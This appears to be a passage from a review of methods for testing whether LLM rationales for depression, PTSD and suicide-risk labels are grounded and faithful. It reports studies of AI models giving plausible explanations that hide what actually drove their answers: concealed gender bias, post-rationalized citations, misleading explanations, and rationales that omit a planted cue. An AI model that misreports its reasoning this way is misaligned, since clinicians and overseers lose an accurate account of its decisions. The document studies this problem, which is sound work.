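The transcript supported 95.3% of the claims. The percentages work out to about 13 unsupported claims and 41 wrong inferences. Even if all 13 unsupported claims also contained a wrong inference, at least 24 of the 41 wrong inferences came from claims that the majority considered supported. Misinterpreting something the patient did say was therefore the more common fault, and searching the transcript for the words would not catch it.

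Per-claim rates also make the rationales look more reliable than they would when read whole. If wrong inferences were spread at random, well over half of seven-claim rationales would contain at least one. Wrong inferences probably cluster in the harder transcripts, which would lower that share, but a clinician who used these rationales every day would still see them regularly.

### How far the annotators agreed

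At least one of the three annotators flagged 33 claims (9.2%) as unsupported. A majority flagged 13 of these, and only one annotator flagged the other 20. At least one annotator flagged 18.9% of the inferences.

Kaliosis and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement they observed ($D_o$) with the disagreement that chance would produce ($D_e$):

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

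As with kappa, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Pairs of annotators agreed 94.8% of the time on whether the transcript supported a claim, but alpha was only 0.424 because nearly every claim had support. These figures imply that two people who called claims unsupported at random, but as rarely as the annotators did, would have agreed about 91% of the time. Annotators agreed 90.9% of the time on whether the inference was right, with an alpha of 0.575, which implies chance agreement of about 79%.

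Kaliosis and colleagues describe these values as moderate to substantial, although both are in the moderate band (0.41 to 0.60) of the scale they cite. The low overall rate of unsupported claims seems fairly reliable, since it stays under 10% even when every claim that anyone flagged is counted. It is much less certain which specific claims were unsupported.

The third question asked annotators whether the model rated severity too low, too high or about right, assuming its inferences were correct. Agreement was barely above chance (alpha = 0.038), and the team dropped the question. Kaliosis and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of judging severity one claim at a time.

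That explanation is plausible, because the model gives one score for the whole interview and a claim such as "The emotional tone is generally neutral" has no severity of its own. To answer the question, an annotator would have to guess how many points the claim had added or removed, because the rationale doesn't include that. A faithful rationale would need to show at least roughly how much each reason counted, so the dropped question came closest to testing faithfulness.

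### Comparing rationales with passages that experts marked

Checking each claim covers only what the model wrote, so it can't show what the model left out. To find omissions, researchers need a list of what the rationale should have mentioned.

Bolegave and Bhattacharya built such a list for *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*. Licensed mental-health professionals read 1,017 social media posts, highlighted the phrases that expressed depression and chose the symptoms present from a list of twelve. The researchers then scored each model's explanation with a weighted sum:

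$$\text{Quality} = 0.3 \cdot \text{span recall} + 0.4 \cdot \text{symptom F1} + 0.3 \cdot \frac{\text{coherence}}{5}$$

Span recall is the share of the experts' phrases that appear in the explanation, allowing for some paraphrase. Symptom F1 compares the symptoms the explanation names with those the experts chose. Coherence is a rating from 1 to 5 that GPT-4.1 gave each explanation.

| Model and prompt | Span recall | Symptom F1 | Coherence | Quality |
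|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 0.618 | 0.546 | 4.932 | 0.700 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no examples | 0.464 | 0.588 | 4.936 | 0.671 |
| GPT-4.1, with examples | 0.578 | 0.587 | 4.987 | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with examples | 0.569 | 0.626 | 4.934 | 0.717 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with examples | 0.454 | 0.592 | 4.952 | 0.670 |

(Without examples, Gemini's output was too irregular to score.)

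The coherence ratings are almost useless for telling the models apart, because GPT-4.1 gave every model, including itself, nearly full marks. It was instructed to consider whether each explanation correctly tied phrases in the post to symptoms, yet by the span measure the explanations missed 38% to 55% of the phrases the experts had marked. An LLM judge of this kind is therefore a poor replacement for comparison with experts.

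A model can raise its span recall by quoting more, because the measure has no penalty for extra quotations. In one post, the writer goes days without eating and can "barely function at all". The experts marked five phrases. GPT-4.1 and Claude, working without examples, between them quoted practically every clause of the post, so they could hardly miss the five. GPT-4.1 also quoted the phrase about barely functioning accurately, but cited it as a sign of anhedonia (loss of interest or pleasure). That inference is doubtful, because the writer says nothing about lost interest and anhedonia is not among the symptoms the experts chose.

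Adding examples to the prompt lowered GPT-4.1's span recall from 0.618 to 0.578 but improved its symptom F1. Bolegave and Bhattacharya suggest that the explanations written without examples were often longer and so covered more of the post. If so, span recall partly measures the length of an explanation.

A highlighted phrase also doesn't show why the expert chose it. For *ReDSM5* (2025), a licensed psychologist labelled every sentence of 1,484 Reddit posts for nine symptoms of depression and wrote a short rationale for each label. With data like this, researchers can compare a model's reasons with the expert's reasons as well as with the passages the expert chose.

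### Finding evidence for a suicide-risk level

*Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest on a related problem, run by CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology. Teams received posts by 125 Reddit users and the suicide-risk level (low, moderate or high) that experts had assigned to each user. The teams' systems had to highlight the phrases that supported the level and write a short summary of the evidence. Two graduate students training in clinical psychology had done the same by hand. On the 13 posts that both marked, their highlights matched with an F1 of 0.96, though the measure also counted partial overlaps.

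The main score for highlights was a form of recall. For each phrase $e$ in the annotators' set $E$, it takes the most similar phrase $h$ among the system's highlights $H$, and then averages:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \max_{h \in H} R_{\text{BERT}}(e, h)$$

Here $R_{\text{BERT}}$ is the recall version of BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of two phrases. A system can therefore get most of the credit for a phrase by highlighting a similar one. Fourteen of the 15 teams scored between 0.850 and 0.944.

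Systems can raise their recall by highlighting more text, so the organisers also reported a weighted recall, which lowers the score when a system highlights more text than the annotators did. The score of the leading team, SophiaADS, fell from 0.944 to 0.489, which means it highlighted roughly twice as much text as the annotators. Another team's score fell from 0.910 to 0.197. The team with the best weighted recall, 0.784, ranked twelfth on plain recall.

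For the summaries, a second model estimated how likely each sentence was to contradict the annotators' summary. The teams' average consistency ranged from 0.873 to 0.979, but a vague summary scores well on this measure because it contradicts very little. Precision and consistency were lower for users at lower risk, whose signs Chim and colleagues suspect are subtler.

These scores measure how well a system finds evidence for a risk level it was given, so the highlights do not explain a decision the system made. The training of MentaLLaMA was similar, because ChatGPT wrote explanations for labels it had been given. SophiaADS relied mainly on a small classifier to pick out the sentences that looked most suicidal, and used an LLM to help when there were too few. Chim and colleagues say that the evidence does not amount to an explanation of anyone's suicide risk.

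The organisers had also left out users the experts considered at no risk, so there was always evidence to find. A newer contest, the IEEE BigData 2026 Cup, is more realistic in this respect. In *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA*, Feng, Martin and colleagues (2026) report that 36% of its 1,635 labelled posts have no evidence phrase. They prompted the model to copy the shortest relevant phrases word for word, or to answer "NONE". Their best single model had a phrase F1 of 0.787.

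*The 3rd IEEE BigData Challenge Cup* says that most current models give a risk prediction "without showing the evidence behind their decisions". The system that Feng and colleagues submitted doesn't show it either, because one group of fine-tuned models chose the risk level and a separately trained group extracted phrases from the post without being told the chosen level. The phrases may be excellent evidence about the poster, but they can't show how the system reached its decision.

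### Accurate quotations and the cause of the label

Several of these researchers call what they measure "faithfulness". Kaliosis and colleagues use the word as the heading for their claim check, and Bolegave and Bhattacharya use it for span recall. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) includes it in its full title and uses it for a test of whether keywords came from the transcript. Over 93% did for two of the models, and 77–81% did for a third.

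Researchers who study summaries and citations also often call a text faithful when its source supports it. But a reader who knows the other meaning could take the 95.3% in the PTSD study as the share of reasons that influenced the score. The study has no evidence about that, and Kaliosis and colleagues say in their limitations that they did not examine how the models arrive at their predictions.

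Span recall can penalise a faithful rationale. If a model based its label on two phrases in a post and quoted only those two, it would lose marks for every other phrase the experts had highlighted. If it used the same two phrases but quoted the whole post, it would get full marks.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in systems that retrieve documents and cite them in their answers. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. For example, a model can write from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cite whichever document mentions it. They call this post-rationalization. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this way.

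Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with better controls. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model five passages and a question, copied four words from its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words from this answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still among the passages.

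The model moved its citation to the altered passage for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third and 2.9% on a set of web questions. Without the added words, it never cited that passage for the claim, except in a handful of answers that repeated a sentence. Raw rates can be badly misleading without this control. In another version of the test, the model cited the altered passage 79–90% of the time, but it had already been citing that passage for a different sentence. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models trained with reinforcement learning to give correct answers, and these models cited no more faithfully.

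These experiments used general-knowledge questions, which a model may answer from memory. It can't know a stranger's symptoms that way, but it could still form an impression from a post's tone or the name of a drug, and then look for symptoms to quote. This could happen more or less often with patients' text than it did in these experiments.

An accurate quotation or observation may still have little bearing on the label. *EDA* (Fu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) assesses depression from video and links each observation about voice or movement to the seconds of the recording where it occurs. A model then checks each observation against the recording. The AI annotations matched human ones 91% of the time. In one dataset, the system recorded a lowered head in 93% of videos with a depression label and 82% of the others. In a second dataset, the figures were 21.8% and 22.0%, so this observation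 did not help tell the groups apart.

Fu and colleagues say that their records don't establish that an observation is correct or relevant. But the part of the system that handles voice and movement calculates its label from the stored records with a fixed formula, so we know that those records contributed to that label, which we don't know for a written rationale. Checking the observations against the recording would not have shown this.

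### Why groundedness still matters

Groundedness is still important. A rationale that attributes a suicide plan to a patient who never mentioned one contains a serious error, even if that claim did not affect the model's label. Someone may copy the claim into the patient's notes, where the next clinician will read it as fact.

An invented claim may also affect the label. LLaMA-3.1-70B wrote its reasons before its PTSD score, so any invented claim in them was part of its input when it produced the score. If the claim influenced the score, the rationale could be faithful to the model's reasoning even though the patient's words don't support it.

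Groundedness is also the property that a clinician can check directly, without access to the model or further experiments. If the rationale quotes the patient word for word, a text search can confirm that the patient used those words. Most CLPsych teams ran software to match their highlights to the original posts, because the LLMs sometimes invented phrases or corrected the posters' typos. A clinician still has to judge what the words mean, and most of the errors in the PTSD study were about meaning.

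The check's practical value depends on the length of the material. The PTSD transcripts averaged about 700 words, which a clinician can read in a few minutes. Reading the whole of such a short text is better than checking only the rationale's claims, because it also reveals what the rationale left out. With years of posts or many hours of therapy sessions, a clinician would have to rely on the model to find the relevant passages, and would be much less likely to notice a missing one.

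## Removing the stated reasons to see whether the label changes

Checking a rationale against the post can show that the patient said something, but testing whether the label depended on it requires changing something and running the model again. The simplest experiment is to delete a fact that the rationale cites and see whether the label changes. If the label stays the same, the model did not need that fact, but it may still have used it. Much of the argument over these experiments is about how to tell whether it did.

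### Deleting facts from an invented post

Take another invented post:

> I haven't slept properly since June. None of my hobbies are fun any more. I was late for work twice this week. This is a throwaway account because my brother is on here.

Suppose a model labels a post "depressed" and explains that the poster reports months of poor sleep, no longer enjoys hobbies and is struggling to get to work on time. Because output can vary between runs, a careful researcher would run the original post and each edited version many times and record the share of runs that return "depressed". Suppose that share is 0.95 for the original post. The table gives invented shares for the edited versions.

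| Phrase | In the rationale? | "Depressed" after deleting it | "Depressed" when nothing else remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor sleep | Yes | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Lost enjoyment | Yes | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Late for work | Yes | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Throwaway account | No | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Poor sleep and lost enjoyment together | Yes | 0.41 | 0.71 |

Deleting either symptom alone barely changes the share of runs labelled "depressed", but deleting both lowers it to 0.41. With only one of them present, the model still answers "depressed" in about 70% of runs. The model needs one of the symptoms, but it makes almost no difference which, so testing only single deletions could wrongly suggest that it ignores both.

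The rationale is partly faithful because it names the two symptoms that matter most. But it also cites the lateness, which has no effect, and omits the throwaway account, which has the largest effect of any single phrase. A model could learn to associate throwaway accounts with depression if people who write about depression often do so anonymously.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, define scores for the two columns of numbers. Let $y$ be the original label, $x_{-f}$ the text with only fact $f$ changed or removed, and $x_{+f}$ the text with $f$ kept and the other changeable facts removed. Over $n$ runs of each edited text,

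$$\text{Necessity}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[M(x_{-f}^{(t)}) \neq y\big], \qquad \text{Sufficiency}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[M(x_{+f}^{(t)}) = y\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Poor sleep has a necessity of 0.06 but a sufficiency of 0.69. The lateness has a necessity of 0.05, which means it has no effect, because 5% of runs on the unedited post also return "not depressed". Without repeated runs on that post, a researcher could mistake this background variation for a small effect.

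Recording only the most common label would hide even more, because none of the four single deletions brings the share below half. All four, including the deletion of the throwaway account, would appear to have no effect.

The result also depends on how the researcher makes the edit. Deleting "I haven't slept properly since June" removes evidence of depression, but replacing it with "I've been sleeping well" also adds evidence against depression. Pawar and colleagues compared the two methods in a task where a model matches clients with financial advisors. The recommendation changed 61.5% of the time when they gave the factor that the model ranked first a very different value, and 53.1% of the time when they marked it as unknown.

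### Cutting short or corrupting the chain of thought

A researcher can also leave the post unchanged and edit the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues did this with Anthropic's Claude models in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short, adding mistakes to intermediate steps, and paraphrasing the text.

If the model gives the same answer after only half of its reasoning, it didn't need the second half. If a planted mistake leaves the answer unchanged, the answer probably didn't depend on that step, although the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Paraphrasing the reasoning tests whether its exact wording carries information that a human reader would miss. If it does, a reworded chain with the same meaning could produce a different answer.

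For a depression label, the researcher might stop the chain after "The poster has slept badly since June" and ask for the label immediately. Or they might change a later step to "The poster still enjoys their hobbies" and let the model continue. *LIFT* (2025) scores such edits by the drop in the log-probability of the original answer. With $c$ for the chain and $c^{(i)}$ for the chain with step $i$ replaced,

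$$\text{Effect of step } i = \log p(y \mid x, c) - \log p(y \mid x, c^{(i)}).$$

If the changed step lowered the probability of "depressed" from 0.95 to 0.60, the score would be about 0.46. The score detects effects too small to change the label, but calculating it requires access to the model's probabilities.

These tests work only when the reasoning comes before the label, which was not the order in the 2023 set-up of Yang and colleagues.

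Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, ran a large version of the experiment on 12 open reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They had another model write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each question, placed it at the start of the tested model's reasoning as if that model had written it, and let the tested model continue.

An output counted as faithful only if it passed two checks. First, the reasoning, any explanation and the answer had to support the same conclusion, both with and without the planted argument, unless the output explicitly identified the reason for a change. Second, the planted argument had to change the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer. By these criteria, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because their parts supported different conclusions and less often because the planted argument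 had no effect.

That figure probably shouldn't be applied to mental-health labels. The seven tasks included mathematics, code and legal decisions, and failures were most common in mathematics and code. The definition is also oddly strict. A model that spots the planted flaw, explains it and returns to its first answer seems to fail the second check because its conclusion hasn't changed, even though most people would call its reasoning good.

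A changed answer doesn't prove that the original reasoning mattered. Cox and colleagues found that a misleading chain of thought could change answers that models could reach without any chain. Cutting a chain short and corrupting it can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether the original reasoning mattered, so researchers need to try both.

Han and colleagues explain that many commercial services prevent outsiders from editing a model's reasoning. When the researchers instead pasted a flawed argument into the conversation, models often treated it as something the user had written. Experiments on these models therefore mostly edit the question.

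### Comparing a concept's effect with how often explanations mention it

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) edit whole concepts, such as a person's age, and compare the concepts that affect a model's answers with those its explanations mention. In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations cited traits, skills and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, GPT-3.5 chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

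To turn this into a score, Matton and colleagues have GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and write edited versions in which one concept has a different value or is missing. The first quantity is the concept's causal effect, which is the average change in the model's answers across these edits:

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_M(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\big\|\, P_M(Y \mid x)\big)$$

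Here $\mathbb{C}'$ is the set of alternative values for concept $C$, and $x_{c \to c'}$ is the question with $c$ changed to $c'$. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of answer probabilities differ and is 0 when they are identical.

The second quantity, EE, is the share of explanations that imply the concept influenced the answer, averaged over the original question and its edited versions. The faithfulness score for a question is then the Pearson correlation between the two lists:

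$$F(x) = \text{corr}\big(\text{CE}(x, C_1), \dots, \text{CE}(x, C_m);\ \text{EE}(x, C_1), \dots, \text{EE}(x, C_m)\big)$$

It is close to 1 when explanations mention influential concepts often and the others rarely. It is negative when they do the opposite.

Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 medical exam questions that each describe a patient. They collected 50 responses to each version of a question and used a statistical model to pool information across questions. The brackets in the table show 90% credible intervals.

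| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, scored highest on both tasks, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. The faults that remain in a high-scoring model can also still be harmful. On the social-bias questions, GPT-3.5's explanations more often concealed a bias, while GPT-4o's more often concealed that it had declined to choose between two people partly because the question mentioned something like their wealth.

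One of the medical questions comes close to mental health. A 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice, is alert and oriented in the emergency department, denies being underweight and refuses hospital meals. The model must choose her long-term treatment from options that include cognitive-behavioural therapy and inpatient psychiatric care. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the concept with the largest effect was her mental status on arrival, "alert and oriented" (0.32), but none of the explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had smaller effects (0.07 and 0.10). The score for this question was -0.27, with an interval from -0.75 to 0.22.

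The score depends on what counts as one concept, and this weakness matters for symptoms. In the invented post above, treating each phrase as a separate concept gives effects of about 0.001 for poor sleep, 0.004 for lost enjoyment, 0 for lateness and 0.283 for the throwaway account. If the explanations mention these in 98%, 96%, 60% and 0% of runs, the correlation is -0.92, close to the least faithful score possible.

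Merging the two symptoms into a single concept that every explanation mentions gives that concept an effect of 1.11 and raises the correlation to 0.63, although neither the model nor its explanations have changed. Symptoms of depression are usually correlated, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. They suggest changing several concepts at once in future work.

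### One hundred medical exam questions

The most direct deletion test on recent medical output comes from Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* They gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical licensing exam. Each model had to answer in at most five reasoning steps, and each step had to include a short reason and an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one cited element at a time in the question with the word "REDACTED" in brackets and asked again. (They describe this as removing steps from the chain of thought, but the edit is to the question.)

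Their main measure is causal density, the average share of these deletions that change the answer:

$$\text{Causal density} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{k_1}{T_1} + \frac{k_2}{T_2} + \dots + \frac{k_N}{T_N}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $T_i$ is the number of steps for question $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of those steps whose cited text changes the answer when it is missing. The result was about 0.10 for all three models, so roughly nine deletions in ten left the answer as it was. Afolabi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models were often justifying answers they had reached in some other way. (A separate experiment in which they planted hints gives them stronger grounds for concern.)

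They also report that deletions helped more than they harmed, which would seriously undermine the rationales if the cited evidence was supposed to support the answer. The claim rests on two rates with very different denominators. The damage rate is the share of deletions that make an answer wrong among questions the model first got right. The rescue rate is the share that make an answer right among questions it first got wrong. ChatGPT-5 first got 92 questions right and 8 wrong.

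The published figures imply that deleting the stated reasons made about 5% of ChatGPT-5's correct answers wrong (damage) and about a third of its wrong answers correct (rescue). Its accuracy fell by two percentage points because it had started with 92 correct answers and only 8 wrong ones. Accuracy also fell by one point for Claude and five points for Gemini. For both models, the confidence interval for the difference between damage and rescue includes zero.

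The 10% figure is more reliable, but Afolabi and colleagues' conclusion from it faces a serious objection, because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same answer. An example in the study's prompt describes a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, and large vacuoles containing microbes in his white blood cells. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. If the silver hair were removed, a competent doctor would still choose this diagnosis from the five options because of the white blood cells. A doctor who honestly listed every clue would therefore also have a low causal density.

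We would therefore expect a causal density of 0.10 from either an unfaithful model or a faithful model with redundant evidence. In the invented post, the three cited facts have an average necessity of only 0.06, although two of them together decide most of the labels. Afolabi and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem. They call their figure a lower bound because deleting one step at a time can't capture how steps interact, and they describe the evidence as likely but not definitive.

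Two further experiments would help to separate the explanations. One is to delete all the cited passages together. If the model still gives the same answer at the same rate, redundancy among the cited reasons can't explain the result. (The model might still infer the answer from the uncited text or the answer options, but then the cited reasons were unnecessary.) The other is to delete uncited passages of similar length. If those deletions change the answer just as often, the citations don't show which parts of the question matter. Afolabi and colleagues leave deleting several steps to future work, and their measures don't include a comparison with uncited text. They also ran the models at default settings, so some of the 10% may be ordinary variation between runs.

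Pawar and colleagues compared cited factors with uncited ones, though not in medicine. They asked eight models to match synthetic clients with financial advisors or rate the risk of synthetic prompts, and to name the three factors that had most influenced each decision. In the advisor task, at least one uncited factor scored higher than the weakest cited factor on necessity in 57.6% of responses, and on sufficiency in 58.1%. In the risk task, the figures were 25.8% and 8.9%.

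The test is harder to pass for client profiles than for prompts. A profile has 18 factors, so any of the 15 uncited ones could have a larger effect than the weakest of the three cited. A prompt contained only three or four risky segments, which often left at most one uncited segment to compare. With only three runs per edit, chance will also have produced some of the mismatches. Still, the order in which models ranked their cited factors correlated only moderately with the measured effects (0.35 to 0.58 on average). The citations were informative about the decisions but did not reliably identify the main causes.

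More reasoning seemed to help GPT-5.4 cite the more sufficient factors when it matched advisors. Without reasoning, it left out a factor that was more sufficient than one it cited in 76% of its responses. At the highest reasoning setting, this fell to 40%. Its ranking of the factors did not improve as steadily.

### Whether an explanation helps predict the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, take a different approach that partly avoids the problem of redundancy. They reason that a faithful explanation should help someone predict the model's answer in a similar case. For example, a model classifies one patient as having heart disease and gives an explanation. A second patient differs only in age. If the model relied on age and the explanation mentions this, a reader has a better chance of predicting the model's answer for the second patient.

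The readers in this experiment were five other language models. Each saw the first case, the model's answer and the second case, and predicted the second answer both with and without the explanation. The score, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

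If the readers were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, NSG would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. A negative value means the explanation made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues applied this to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, three of them medical (heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence). In most pairs, both cases were real records that differed in at most two features, so no model had to write an edited version of a case. Explanations made predictions more accurate for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%.

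This is good evidence that the explanations are informative. But a plausible explanation might help a reader whatever its source, so Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The original model's own explanations did better in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG, and this small gain is the part that seems to reflect self-knowledge. The replacement explanations still scored between 28.0% and 33.2%, so most of the benefit was available from a model with no access to the original model's reasoning.

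However, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations misled all five readers in the models for which the paper lists rates. The smallest model had the highest rate, while GPT-5.2 had a rate of 7.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 had 6.4%. In one dilemma about a self-driving car, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal, but when the genders were reversed, it chose to have the car swerve into the men.

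Average NSG was 6.0% on moral dilemmas and 42.8% on the diabetes data, and for some pairings of model and dataset the explanations didn't help or made predictions worse. In the breast cancer data, radiation therapy was linked to the largest increase in highly misleading explanations, which were 1.83 times as likely when two patients differed in whether they had received it as when they did not. Inconsistent answers explain only part of the shortfall in NSG. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the model's usual answers perfectly would have reached an NSG of at most 77.8%, but the measured value was 35.6%.

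These results don't contradict those of Afolabi and colleagues, because a rationale can list several reasons that are individually unnecessary and still help a reader predict roughly what would change the answer. In the invented post, someone who trusted the rationale would expect the label to change if both symptoms were removed, and it did in 59% of runs. They would also expect the label to stay the same if the throwaway account were removed, but it changed in 28% of runs.

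How well this carries over to mental-health text is uncertain. These datasets describe each patient as a short list of named features, such as blood pressure and type of chest pain, so a model has few unexpected cues to use. In a Reddit post, it could also use tone, spelling or remarks about throwaway accounts. Mayne and colleagues show that the method can work on data that isn't in tables if another model writes the edited cases, but they have also criticised that approach because it can produce medically inconsistent patients. They add that NSG is an average, so it may offer too little assurance where a rare failure would be serious.

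### How little of this concerns mental-health labels

Intervention tests on mental-health labels are very rare. ArXiv, where most of this research appears, seems to have no study as of late 2026 that deletes the symptoms cited in an LLM's rationale from a post about depression, stress or suicide and reports how often the label changes. A clinical journal may have published one. The closest studies each lack an important part of the test.

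The closest test to removing a model's stated reasons is in *DepressionAgent* (2026), which describes a system that assesses depression from the transcript, soundtrack and picture of YouTube video diaries. To check whether the system relied on people saying they were depressed, the researchers removed explicit depression-related terms from the transcripts, and accuracy fell from 92.43% to 90.17%. Removing every sentence that contained such a term lowered accuracy to 86.89% and reduced the share of depression cases the system found from 93.67% to 82.65%.

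*DepressionAgent* presents this as evidence that the system draws on more than diagnostic keywords. That may be right, but the researchers left the soundtrack unchanged, and the underlying model processes audio directly, so the deleted words were still in its input. They also used a set of terms to choose which words to delete, regardless of the reasons the system had given. The experiment shows that explicit language affects the labels, but it can't show whether the explanations report that influence accurately.

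Earlier work tested classifiers that don't write rationales. *DECK* (2022) checked how small BERT-type language models trained to detect depression respond when a text does or does not contain a particular symptom. Suicidal thoughts caused failures most often. BERT behaved incorrectly both when they were present and when they were absent, ALBERT failed when they were present, and RoBERTa failed when they were absent. In dementia research, *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) masks the words that an attribution method ranks as most important, measures the change in the predicted probability of dementia, and then restores the words to see whether the prediction recovers. This is closer to a test of faithfulness, but the explanation it tests is a ranking of words calculated from the model.

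Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked inside an ALBERT model trained to detect suicidal thoughts in Reddit posts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of simpler features, to measure how distinctly the model represented topics such as family problems. Adding synthetic posts on neglected topics to the training data made most topics more distinct. For relationship problems, the distance from ordinary Reddit text rose from 0.178 to 0.513.

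A model can represent a topic clearly without using it to choose a label. Ghanadian and colleagues say that their distances don't establish causal importance, and they propose amplifying or suppressing individual features in future work to see whether predictions change.

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, applied a similar method to a much larger model, Gemma-3-27B. They averaged its activations over descriptions of mood symptoms, physical symptoms and suicidal thoughts from clinical questionnaires and manuals, then measured new text along the resulting directions. A single depression direction separated depressive from non-depressive text with an AUC of 0.789. In their pilot, one source of descriptions stood apart from the rest only because it used bullet points, a warning that formatting can affect the results.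 In the main analysis, they read activations without altering them and did not ask the model for a label or a rationale, so the results don't show whether the model would use these directions to justify a diagnosis.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds the missing removal step, though apparently not for mental health. The researchers use a sparse autoencoder to find features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it writes a chain of thought. They then remove these shared features and measure how much the probability of the answer drops. The drop varied considerably by layer, and the overlap between features did not reliably predict it. A depression feature that is active during both the label and the rationale would therefore be a promising sign that the label depends on it, but only removing the feature could show that it does.

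A direct test on posts would be easier and would also work with commercial models. A researcher could ask a model for a label and reasons, then use the sentence-by-sentence annotations in *ReDSM5* to delete the sentences for each symptom it cites, first one symptom at a time and then all together. For comparison, the researcher could delete the same number of other sentences. Running the unedited posts several times would show how often the label changes without any deletions.

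## Planting a cue to see whether the rationale admits it

Researchers can add a cue that is likely to change the label and check whether the model's rationale mentions it. Deletion experiments work in the other direction, starting from the reasons a model gives and testing whether they affected the label. With an added cue, researchers don't have to guess which of several overlapping symptoms the model relied on, because the inputs with and without the cue are otherwise identical.

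### How the acknowledgement rate works

The researcher asks about each case twice, once without the cue and once with it. Let $y_i$ be the label for case $i$ without the cue, $y'_i$ the label with it, and $t_i$ the label that the cue points to. The influenced cases are those in which the label moved to $t_i$:

$$I = \{\, i : y_i \neq t_i \ \text{ and } \ y'_i = t_i \,\}$$

The acknowledgement rate is the share of these cases in which the rationale mentions the cue. With $m_i = 1$ if it does and 0 if it doesn't,

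$$\text{Acknowledgement rate} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} m_i$$

Suppose a model labels 120 of 200 patients "depressed" based on their interview transcripts. A researcher adds the line "Referral note from family doctor: probably just stress" above every transcript and runs the model again. Thirty of the 120 labels change to "not depressed". For one of these patients, the first rationale listed early waking, low mood and a loss of interest in friends. The new rationale describes tiredness and worry about deadlines as an understandable reaction to a demanding job. If 6 of the 30 new rationales mention the note, the acknowledgement rate is 20%.

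A clinician who reads one of the other 24 rationales will think the model reached its view from the interview alone, and may treat that view as a second opinion confirming the doctor's, even though it is partly based on the doctor's note. The rationales may still contain nothing false, since the patient may really be worried about deadlines. The model also isn't necessarily wrong to consider the note, because the doctor has met the patient.

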